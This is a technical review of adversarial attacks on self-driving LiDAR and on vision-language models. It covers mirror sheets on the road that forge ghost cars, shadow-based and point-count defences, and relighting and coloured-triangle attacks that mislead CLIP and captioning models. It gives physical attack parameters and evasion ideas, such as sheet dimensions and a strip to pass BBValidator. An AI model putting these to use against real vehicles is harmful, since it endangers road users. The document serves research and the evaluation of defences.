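Many self-driving cars carry a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with its own infrared laser pulses. Its scans also contain shadows, which are regions without measurements. Defenders can use these shadows to detect fake objects, and attackers can forge a shadow to make a car appear on an empty road.

### Why objects leave gaps in a scan

The sensor sends out a short pulse and measures the time, Δ*t*, until the light comes back. The light travels there and back at speed *c*, so

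distance = *c* × Δ*t* / 2

A laser pulse that returns after 67 nanoseconds has hit something 10 m away. A typical rotating LiDAR takes this measurement in every direction with a vertical stack of lasers, often 64. The result is a point cloud, a list of positions in space with the strength of each return.

A pulse stops at the first solid surface it hits, so the region behind an object stays empty. This region is the object's LiDAR shadow, and similar triangles give its length on a level road. Suppose the sensor is at height *H* and the far side of an object of height *h* is at distance *d*. The beam that just clears the object has dropped by *H* − *h* over that distance. It has to drop by another *h* to reach the road, so

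shadow length = *d* × *h* / (*H* − *h*)

The table uses a sensor 1.73 m above the road.

| Object height | Shadow at 10 m | Shadow at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (a traffic cone) | 4 m | 8 m |
| 1.0 m (a small child) | 14 m | 27 m |
| 1.5 m (a car) | 65 m | 130 m |
| 1.73 m or more (a van) | No end | No end |

Software can try to brighten a camera shadow, where light is only dimmed. A LiDAR shadow is missing data, so software can't brighten it, and it has no equivalent of the shadow coefficient, *k*. LiDAR shadows also differ in direction because the sensor is its own light source. They always point away from the sensor, day and night, and change as the car moves.

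A gap in a laser scan is ambiguous in the same way as a dark pixel in an image. The pixel can come from grey paint or shaded white paint, and the gap can come from a solid object in front or a surface that sent no light back.

### Checking that an object has a shadow

Attackers can create fake LiDAR points by firing carefully timed laser pulses at the sensor. Enough fake points in the right arrangement can make detection software report a "ghost" car or pedestrian. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) proposed checking whether each reported object has the shadow a real one would cast. They first looked for shadows by hand in 120 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of LiDAR scans and photographs from the streets of Karlsruhe, and found them for 597 of 607 objects.

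An attacker can't easily fake such a shadow for a ghost object. The sensor keeps only the strongest return for each pulse, so each fake point replaces one real point, and the attacker can remove only as many road points as they can add fake ones. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) put the limit at 200 points, based on tests with a 16-laser sensor. In KITTI, a two-by-two-metre patch of road contains about 860 points at 5 to 10 m, but only about 200 at 15 to 20 m. Hau and colleagues claim that their method works up to 10 m, because further away an attacker could remove enough points to create a convincing shadow.

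In the first of three steps, Shadow-Catcher draws lines from the sensor past the outermost corners of the reported object and uses the length formula to mark where the shadow should be. It examines only the lowest 20 cm above the road, which excludes most branches and signs.

It then scores any points it finds there. Points just behind the object and near the shadow's centre line count most, because stray measurements are more likely at the edges. If *u* is a point's position along the shadow and *v* its position from the centre line to the side, both from 0 to 1, its weight is

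weight = 0.5^(*u*/α) × 0.5^(*v*/α)

where α controls how fast the weight falls. The program averages the weights and rescales the result so that 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. With α = 1, points spread evenly over open road would score about 0.36. A score of 0.2 or more counts as anomalous.

Because the score is an average, one fake point in the middle of a real pedestrian's shadow can make the pedestrian look like a ghost. To address this, a third step groups neighbouring points into clusters and uses the number and density of the clusters to distinguish ghosts, whose shadows still contain plenty of road, from real objects with a few points added behind them. This step was 96% accurate, and Hau and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need at least 200 points to make a typical real object look like a ghost.

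### How reliable the check is

To test the scoring step, Hau and colleagues inserted ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 m ahead of the sensor in 600 KITTI scenes. The step detected 94% of the ghosts and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real objects. The scenes they had examined by hand contained about five objects each. If the errors were independent, about 30% of such scenes would have at least one false alarm, though the third step corrects some of these false alarms. The test used KITTI's hand-labelled object positions, which are more accurate than the boxes a detector would produce.

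Missed ghosts were usually in places where the scan was already empty, so there were no road points to reveal them. False alarms usually came from real objects with a larger object behind them, which put points into their shadows.

An attacker can exploit the first weakness. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested Shadow-Catcher against the frustum attack, which places fake points in front of or behind a real object, along the same line of sight. Shadow-Catcher did poorly at detecting this attack and at accepting normal objects. It probably missed some attacks because fake points behind a real car are already in that car's shadow.

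### A false car made from a mirror sheet

In *Shadow Hack*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2024) proposed an attack that forges an object's shadow without the object. They tested it fully in *Invisible but Detected* (USENIX Security 2025). The attacker lays a flat mirror sheet on the road. Asphalt scatters a laser pulse in all directions, so some of the light returns to the sensor, but a mirror reflects the pulse onwards and upwards. The sensor gets no points from the sheet, which leaves a gap like an object's shadow, and the detector reports a car there.

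A detector can learn from the labels in the KITTI dataset that a gap in the laser points on the road means a car. KITTI's annotators could see photographs as well as laser scans, so they also labelled cars that the laser had hardly hit. Of 28,242 labelled cars, Kobayashi and colleagues counted 332 with no laser points and about 2,800 with ten or fewer.

The sheet is a trapezoid, and the attacker optimises its length and the widths of its two ends. For each shape, a program removes the corresponding points from a scan of an empty road, runs the detector and repeats this for distances from 7 to 17 m. The score is the number of distances at which the detector reports a car with a confidence above a set threshold. Sheets shorter than 5 m worked less well in preliminary tests, so the team fixed the length at 5 m and varied the widths from 1 to 4 m. Two shapes tied for the best score, and the team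 chose the smaller, which has ends of 1.4 and 1.6 m but still needs 7.5 square metres of mirror.

### Results in simulation and on a road

The main target was PointPillars, a widely used detector that divides the scan into vertical columns. In a simulated Tokyo street, PointPillars reported the false car in every frame when the sheet was 11 to 21 m away, and in none at 9 m or less. The simulation used ten frames per distance and assumed that the sheet never returned a point. Success rates were similar in four other simulated streets.

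The attack removes little data. The simulated sensor had 64 lasers spread over 45 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring scan lines meet the road about 0.7 m apart at a distance of 10 m and 2.9 m apart at 20 m. At that spacing, a 5 m sheet at 20 m interrupts only one or two lines. The line spacing also explains why the distances at which the attack works depend on the sensor. With a 128-laser model, the attack worked at 4 to 12 m and from 21 m, but failed at 14 to 18 m, where the lines lie close together.

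For the physical test, the team put a sheet on a road and took 50 scans from each of five distances with a stationary sensor.

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

Scans from a fixed sensor are nearly identical, so 100% means that the attack worked at one spot, not in 50 separate trials. The effective range was also much shorter than in simulation, where both detectors failed at 20 m almost every time. A car at 50 km/h covers the distance from 15 m to 10 m in less than 0.4 seconds. Kobayashi and colleagues expect emergency braking, but no car was driving in this test. Detections also counted if their confidence was above 0.1, which is a low threshold for stopping a car.

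The attack fails against some detectors. PointRCNN, which looks for points that belong to objects and ignores gaps, never reported the false car. PointPillars also resisted the attack when the team trained it on nuScenes or Lyft, two other driving datasets, which label only objects with LiDAR points. Relabelling KITTI by a similar rule made the attack much less effective, so the vulnerability comes largely from labelling objects that have no LiDAR points. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that developers still need labels for hidden objects, so that cars can keep track of vehicles that briefly disappear from view.

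A camera can help, depending on how the vehicle combines its sensors. In a simulated drive toward the sheet, PointPillars detected the false car in 33 of 80 frames and the camera software in none. The combined system accepted a car if either sensor detected one, so the attack still worked. Requiring both sensors to detect the car would have stopped the attack, but the system would then miss real cars whenever either sensor failed to detect them, for example at night.

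The sheet has practical problems too. The team had to stiffen it with corrugated plastic, and water droplets on it scatter enough light back to spoil the gap. But it looks like a puddle from a distance, which makes it less suspicious. Real puddles can also reflect laser pulses away, so it would be worth testing whether KITTI-trained detectors falsely report cars on wet roads even when there is no attack.

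### Counting the points in the box

The team's defence, BBValidator, relies on the fact that the false car contains almost no points. It runs after the detector:

1. The detector draws a box around each object it reports.
2. BBValidator raises the bottom of the box slightly to exclude points on the road surface.
3. It counts the points left inside.
4. If the count is below a threshold, it discards the object.

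The reported 100% success rate comes from 111 frames in which the attack had fooled PointPillars. BBValidator removed the false car from all of them when it raised the bottom of the box by 5 cm and required at least 8 points inside. Without raising the bottom, it needed a threshold of 19 points, because some road points remained in the box. Kobayashi and colleagues chose these settings using the same 111 frames, so the test shows that suitable settings exist but not how well they would work on new attacks.

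Ordinary detection appears to suffer little. Across all the settings, PointPillars' average precision for cars on KITTI stayed within about 0.01 of its original 77.29. This result doesn't cover pedestrians, who return fewer points. Hau and colleagues counted an average of 16 points for a pedestrian 45 to 50 m away, so a threshold of 19 would discard many pedestrians at that distance, and the threshold of 8 is safer.

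The team did not test an adaptive attacker, who might, for example, stand a strip of cardboard on the sheet. At 10 m, a strip 50 cm wide and 20 cm tall would catch at least one scan line, and a sensor that measures every 0.35 degrees would get about 8 points from each line. That would be enough to pass the more lenient setting, if the detector still detected a car. The strip would make the attack easier to notice, and a defender could raise the threshold. The published code and data cover the shape search and BBValidator, so this attack would be fairly easy to test.

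### Would a shadow check catch it?

Shadow-Catcher would probably detect this attack, although no one appears to have published a test of it. The false car sits on the sheet, and the road behind it returns points as usual. A real car 1.5 m tall and 10 m away would hide 65 m of that road. To imitate this, the attacker would need a far longer sheet, or at least one that clears the part of the shadow that counts most. The cardboard strip wouldn't help the attacker do this, so the two checks would complement each other. The main uncertainty is distance, since Hau and colleagues tested ghosts no more than 8 m away and the physical attack worked at 10 and 15 m.

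Checks that start from the gap could make things worse. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) describes a method that searches for empty regions and then locates the object that should have caused each one. This can reveal a real obstacle that an attacker has hidden from the detector, but a mirror sheet could lead the method to infer an obstacle that isn't there. *You Can't See Me* (2022) proposes a related check that raises an alarm if more than about 15 cubic metres of shadow remain unexplained. This check might attribute the gap to the false car, and the gap above a flat sheet may be too small to trigger the alarm anyway.

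A real object's LiDAR shadow also shrinks in proportion to the object's distance as the car approaches. A cone's shadow shortens from 8 m to 4 m as the car goes from 20 m away to 10 m away, while the gap from the sheet stays 5 m long. Software could look for this difference by comparing successive scans, but the wide spacing of the scan lines would make it hard to measure far away.

Upright mirrors are harder for a shadow check to catch. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used roadside mirrors to reflect a car's laser pulses onto a real object and back, so that a copy of the object appeared behind the mirror. The mirror also copies the empty region behind the object and blocks the real road behind the mirror, so the phantom should have a convincing shadow. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for unusually dim points that appear to lie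 behind a large flat surface. On nine recordings of the mirror attack, it removed 96% of the phantom's points and almost no others. It ignores the road surface when searching for mirrors, so it isn't designed to find a sheet lying flat on the asphalt.

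## Relit scenes and vision-language models

Relighting changes the light across a whole image, for example by moving the sun or adding a coloured lamp, whereas shadows, discs and stripes of light change only part of a scene. The attacker uses software that re-renders a photograph under new lighting, and searches for lighting that causes an error. Recent studies use this to attack the captions and answers that vision-language models produce. However, the software may also alter the objects, and if a relit cat no longer looks like a cat, a model that calls it something else hasn't made a mistake.

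### Relighting a face

An early attack of this kind targeted face recognition. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, describe the light on a face with nine numbers, called spherical harmonic coefficients. One sets the overall brightness, three set the main direction of the light, and five add slightly finer variation. Together with an estimate of which way each point of the face is turned, they give the shading, or how much light each point receives. The program then calculates

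new pixel value = old pixel value × new shading / old shading

If the shading on the left cheek falls from 0.8 to 0.4, every pixel there is half as bright, whatever the skin colour. The reflectance cancels, as it does for a cast shadow, so this method can't redraw the face. It also can't add the nose's shadow, because the formula uses only the direction each point faces.

The attack takes ten gradient steps to make the face's embedding as different as possible from the original. Each of the nine numbers can move by at most ε. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect as the chance that the software rates two photographs of one person as more alike than two of different people. A perfect system scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. They computed all the lighting on FaceNet and reused it on the other two systems.

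| System | Year | Original photographs | Random light, ε = 0.8 | Computed light, ε = 0.4 | Computed light, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 2015 | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.725 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 0.946 | 0.877 | 0.839 | 0.730 |

Random light moves each number by only half the limit on average, while computed light can move all nine to the limit. A fairer comparison is therefore between random light with a limit of 0.8 and computed light with a limit of 0.4. Computed light still does more damage, but by 3 to 6 points instead of 14 to 23.

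In a physical test with one volunteer, a robotic arm moved a light bulb until the lighting on the face matched the computed pattern as closely as possible. FaceNet's similarity score between the volunteer and a reference photograph fell from 0.71 to 0.31 when the lighting was applied digitally, but only to 0.59 with the bulb, which is about 30% of the digital drop.

### How a diffusion model relights a photograph

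The face method needs an estimate of the surface's shape, which is hard to get for an arbitrary scene. Newer attacks use IC-Light, a diffusion model that learns from examples how light changes a picture. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2025), in *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing*, explain how it works. To relight a photograph, the program takes four steps:

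1. An encoder compresses the photograph into a small grid of numbers.
2. The program fills a second grid with random noise.
3. A network removes the noise from the second grid in stages, guided by the compressed photograph and a description of the new light.
4. A decoder turns the finished grid into a picture.

The description can be text such as "sunlight from the left side", a background picture, or a small map of the light from every direction. The project page, *IC-Light*, also lets users set the starting grid. Selecting "left" makes it white on the left and black on the right.

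For training, the program makes a second version of a picture with the same surface colours but different light. The network learns to recover the original from this version. The training set has more than 10 million examples, including about 6 million ordinary images, 4 million computer renderings, and studio photographs of objects lit by one lamp at a time.

The network generates every pixel anew, so it could change an object's colour or shape. To discourage this, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala use the fact that a picture taken under two lamps equals the sum of the pictures taken under each lamp alone. During training, they penalise outputs that break this rule. Without the penalty, accuracy on 50,000 unseen renderings fell from 23.7 to 20.3 dB, and in some pictures the difference between red and blue vanished.

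Even with the penalty, 23.7 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 17 levels out of 255. The penalty applies only inside a mask around the main object, so it does little to protect the background.

Other researchers have found errors in IC-Light's output. *3DPR* (2025) tested it on faces and found weak highlights and cast shadows, and a lower identity score than the paper's own method (0.913 against 0.943). *Neural Gaffer* (2024) found that IC-Light's highlights moved inconsistently as the light rotated. Both papers present competing methods. *AD-Relight* (2026), which builds on IC-Light, notes that diffusion relighting can copy the colour of the floor onto an inserted banner instead of the colour of the light.

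### Searching for three harmful lamps

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used IC-Light in the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA). Each lighting set-up has three lamps, with four numbers per lamp: two for its position in the picture, one for its intensity and one for its radius. The brightness that a lamp adds at any point is

intensity × exp(−distance² / (2 × radius²))

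A lamp with an intensity of 0.8 and a radius of 40 pixels adds 0.8 at its centre, 0.49 at a distance of 40 pixels and 0.11 at 80 pixels. The program adds the light from the three lamps and uses the total to guide IC-Light. The lamps have no depth, so the formula doesn't determine where a real lamp would have to stand or what shadows it would cast.

The main search targets CLIP, which classifies a photograph by choosing the best match from 80 labels. Liu and colleagues regard IC-Light as non-differentiable because of its repeated denoising, so they use CMA-ES, a search method that doesn't need gradients. Each round, CMA-ES draws 20 lighting set-ups from a bell-shaped distribution, and IC-Light relights the photograph with each. CMA-ES then shifts the distribution towards the set-ups that most reduce CLIP's confidence in the correct label. Over 200 rounds, IC-Light relights one photograph 4,000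 times.

Two penalties are meant to keep the result natural and varied. One uses LPIPS to limit how much the relit picture differs from the original, and the other keeps the lamps at least 50 pixels apart. The printed formula adds these penalties to a term the attack is supposed to maximise, which would reward unnatural pictures. The code may well use the correct signs, but readers can't tell from the formula how strongly the penalties worked.

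ITA lowered the accuracy of four versions of CLIP from 93–98% to 46–84% on 300 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Liu and colleagues then gave the relit pictures to six models that write captions and answer questions, without running a new search. GPT-4 graded the captions for consistency and the answers for correctness, both in percent.

| Model | Year | Captions: original, random light, ITA | Answers: original, random light, ITA |
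|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | 78.6, 69.0, 63.7 | 68, 59, 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2024 | 72.1, 69.2, 61.6 | 64, 50, 43 |
| OpenFlamingo | 2023 | 70.2, 66.4, 53.9 | 45, 40, 19 |
| BLIP-2 with a CLIP encoder | 2023 | 75.1, 67.4, 60.9 | 63, 48, 38 |
| BLIP-2 with an EVA-CLIP encoder | 2023 | 75.0, 69.5, 62.0 | 54, 51, 33 |
| InstructBLIP | 2023 | 76.5, 69.0, 63.2 | 68, 57, 44 |

Random light alone can cause much of the performance loss. It accounts for 14 of the 21 points LLaVA-1.6 lost in question answering, but only 5 of the 26 OpenFlamingo lost. On the OpenCLIP version of CLIP, random light lowered accuracy from 97% to 71%, and the search lowered it further to 46%.

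### Has the light changed, or the object?

The random-light baseline shows that the search matters, but it can't separate the effect of the new light from the effect of altered objects. Both the random and the optimised pictures went through IC-Light, while the originals did not. If IC-Light blurs a small object or redraws it as something else, that error appears in both columns.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to score how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale. The originals averaged 3.65, the randomly relit pictures between 2.24 and 2.56, and the optimised ones between 2.11 and 2.17. By the paper's own measure, relighting makes photographs look clearly less natural. The score doesn't establish that a person would still recognise the object, and the change in lighting could also cause errors in GPT-4o's scoring.

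One simple control would be to run IC-Light with lighting close to the original and count the remaining errors. Another would be to ask people to name the objects in the relit pictures, then discard any pictures whose objects they can't recognise. Photographs of real scenes under real lamps would avoid the problem altogether.

### Lighting proposed by GPT-4o

In *Light as Deception*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paid more attention to unwanted changes and found that guiding IC-Light with text or a background picture altered the scene's content, especially behind the main object. Their attack, LightD, uses a plain colour gradient as the guide instead. GPT-4o is given the photograph and suggests two colours and a direction to suit it. A simple function draws the gradient, and IC-Light relights the photograph to match.

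LightD then refines the lighting in two stages. The first adjusts the colours and how much of the gradient each occupies. The second changes individual pixels of the gradient picture, averaging over several resized copies. The goal is to move the target model's interpretation of the image away from the correct text while keeping the image close to the original, as measured by CLIP.

Both stages backpropagate from the target model through IC-Light, so the attacker needs the target model's weights. They also show that an attacker can differentiate through IC-Light in practice, so ITA did not have to use a gradient-free search.

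The table shows results on 1,000 COCO pictures. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Higher scores are better and can exceed 1.

| Model | Year | CIDEr, original | CIDEr, LightD | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, LightD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPCap | 2021 | 1.09 | 0.21 | – | – |
| BLIP | 2022 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 86.5% | 58.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 2023 | 1.33 | 0.81 | 56.8% | 40.3% |

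GPT-4o contributes very little to the attack. BLIP-2's CIDEr score was 0.83 when the attack started from random colours and 0.81 when it started from GPT-4o's suggestions. Yang and colleagues present the suggestions mainly as a way to make the pictures look more natural.

Most of the effect comes from editing the pixels of the gradient picture. Editing only those pixels lowered BLIP-2's score from 1.33 to 0.87, while adjusting only the colours and their weights lowered it to 1.14, about 37% of the full reduction. A person could imitate the colour and weight changes with coloured lamps, but a gradient with thousands of separately adjusted pixels may not correspond to any real light.

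The evidence that the attack leaves objects unaltered is weaker for LightD than in the ITA study. LightD's random baseline changes only the starting colours and then runs the full attack, so none of the results measure the effect of ordinary relighting. To show that the relit pictures look natural, Yang and colleagues rely on examples and NIQE, an automatic quality measure for which lower scores are better. In the CLIPCap test, the attacked pictures scored 8.65 and the real photographs 9.53. Relit pictures can't be more natural than real photographs, so NIQE must be at least partly measuring something other than naturalness.

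### A coloured triangle instead of a new scene

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, from April 2026, uses real light instead of a relighting model. Its attack, MSLA, shines a coloured triangle into the scene with a torch, a transparent coloured sheet and a paper cut-out, much as the mirror attack did with sunlight. The paper describes MSLA as the first physical attack on vision-language models.

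Nine numbers define the triangle: two for the centre of a circle, one for its radius, three for the colour, and three for the angles that place the corners on the circle. All three angles can be chosen freely, so the triangle can have any shape, whereas the mirror attack allowed only right-angled triangles. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers no more than about 5% of the picture.

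In the digital version, the program paints the triangle at 50% opacity. With ordinary blending, a pure blue triangle changes a white pixel from (255, 255, 255) to (128, 128, 255). No real light could do this, which is also true of some of the mirror attack's digital patches.

A genetic algorithm tests 50 triangles per round for up to 200 rounds and stops as soon as the model picks a wrong label. It needs the model's confidence in all 80 labels, but not its weights. For each triangle, it calculates

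score = log(confidence in the correct label) − entropy

and keeps the lowest scores. Entropy is high when the model spreads its confidence over many labels, so the search favours triangles that leave the model undecided.

The paper compares this score with two simpler ones. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 44% when the attack used plain confidence, 31% when it used the logarithm of confidence, and 29% when it also added entropy. The 13-point gap between the first two is puzzling because the algorithm chooses parents by tournament, which normally depends only on which triangle scores lower, and taking a logarithm never changes that order. The gap must therefore come from chance or some other difference between the runs, so the 2-point gain from entropy may mean little.

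MSLA used the same 300 photographs as ITA. The table gives each CLIP version's accuracy.

| CLIP version | Year | Original | ITA | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 2021 | 97% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 2023 | 98% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 2023 | 98% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 2021 | 93% | 51% | 11% |

A triangle on 5% of the picture therefore did more damage than new light on the whole scene. This may be partly because MSLA can test 10,000 triangles per photograph, while ITA can test only 4,000 lighting set-ups. MSLA's result is also easier to interpret, because everything outside the triangle is unchanged. But the paper has no random-triangle baseline to show how much the search adds.

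The team then gave the altered pictures to the same six captioning and question-answering models as in the ITA study, again without running a new search.

| Model | Caption score | Points lost | Correct answers | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.2 | 22.4 | 24% | 44 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 56.3 | 15.8 | 26% | 38 |
| OpenFlamingo | 41.7 | 28.5 | 3% | 42 |
| BLIP-2 with a CLIP encoder | 53.9 | 21.2 | 6% | 57 |
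| BLIP-2 with an EVA-CLIP encoder | 49.9 | 25.1 | 10% | 44 |
| InstructBLIP | 59.4 | 17.1 | 15% | 53 |

These models use the image encoders that the search attacked, so the encoders' errors carry over to the text. One model described a tyre as a pink umbrella. The table only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that larger models resist better. LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, lost more caption points than InstructBLIP, with 4.1 billion.

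### The triangle in a real room

For the physical test, the team filmed everyday objects for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. They ran the search on frames from the unlit video, starting from the colour the plastic sheet produced on that camera. They then cut out the triangle with the help of a protractor, projected it onto the scene and filmed again.

With the triangle, one model described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink", and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. The team selected these frames because the models had failed on them, so the frames show that such errors are possible but can't be used to estimate how common they are. For classification, the paper gives the share of misclassified frames in individual example videos but no average over a stated set of objects.

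The physical results also don't follow the digital ranking. OpenAI CLIP was the easiest version to mislead on image files, yet the paper lists it among the models with lower attack success rates on video. EVA-CLIP was the hardest to mislead digitally but had one of the higher attack success rates on video. A digital score therefore seems a poor guide to which model would fail in a real room.

The camera stood still throughout. The paper gives no light levels and reports no test with an arbitrary triangle of the same colour. It also includes no test of whether viewers notice the triangle.

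### Newer models and possible defences

The newest model attacked in these three studies of vision-language models is LLaVA-1.6, from January 2024. MSLA dates from April 2026 but reuses ITA's list of models. There appears to be no published relighting test on a general vision-language model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether current models make the same mistakes.

Research has moved on to systems that act on visual input. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, presented at CVPR 2026, attacks agents that follow spoken or written directions through a building. One version of the attack keeps the indoor lighting at a harmful level throughout, and the other switches lights on or off at critical moments. Both made two navigation models fail more often. A person could make these changes with a light switch or dimmer, so they are more plausible than a finely adjusted gradient.

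The papers on ITA, LightD and MSLA test no defences. An obvious one to try is training on relit images with their original labels, and IC-Light could produce many such images. But if IC-Light alters some of the objects, their labels will be wrong. Training on random lighting may also leave the model vulnerable to an attacker who searches for lighting that fools it, as sign classifiers trained on random shadows remained vulnerable to shadows found by search.

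*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) presents FLARE, an optimised physical light attack on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. According to the paper's subtitle, robustness to illumination can also leave these models "blind to color". A robot that ignores coloured light may also ignore the difference between a red cup and a blue one, so any test of models trained on relit images should include tasks that depend on colour.
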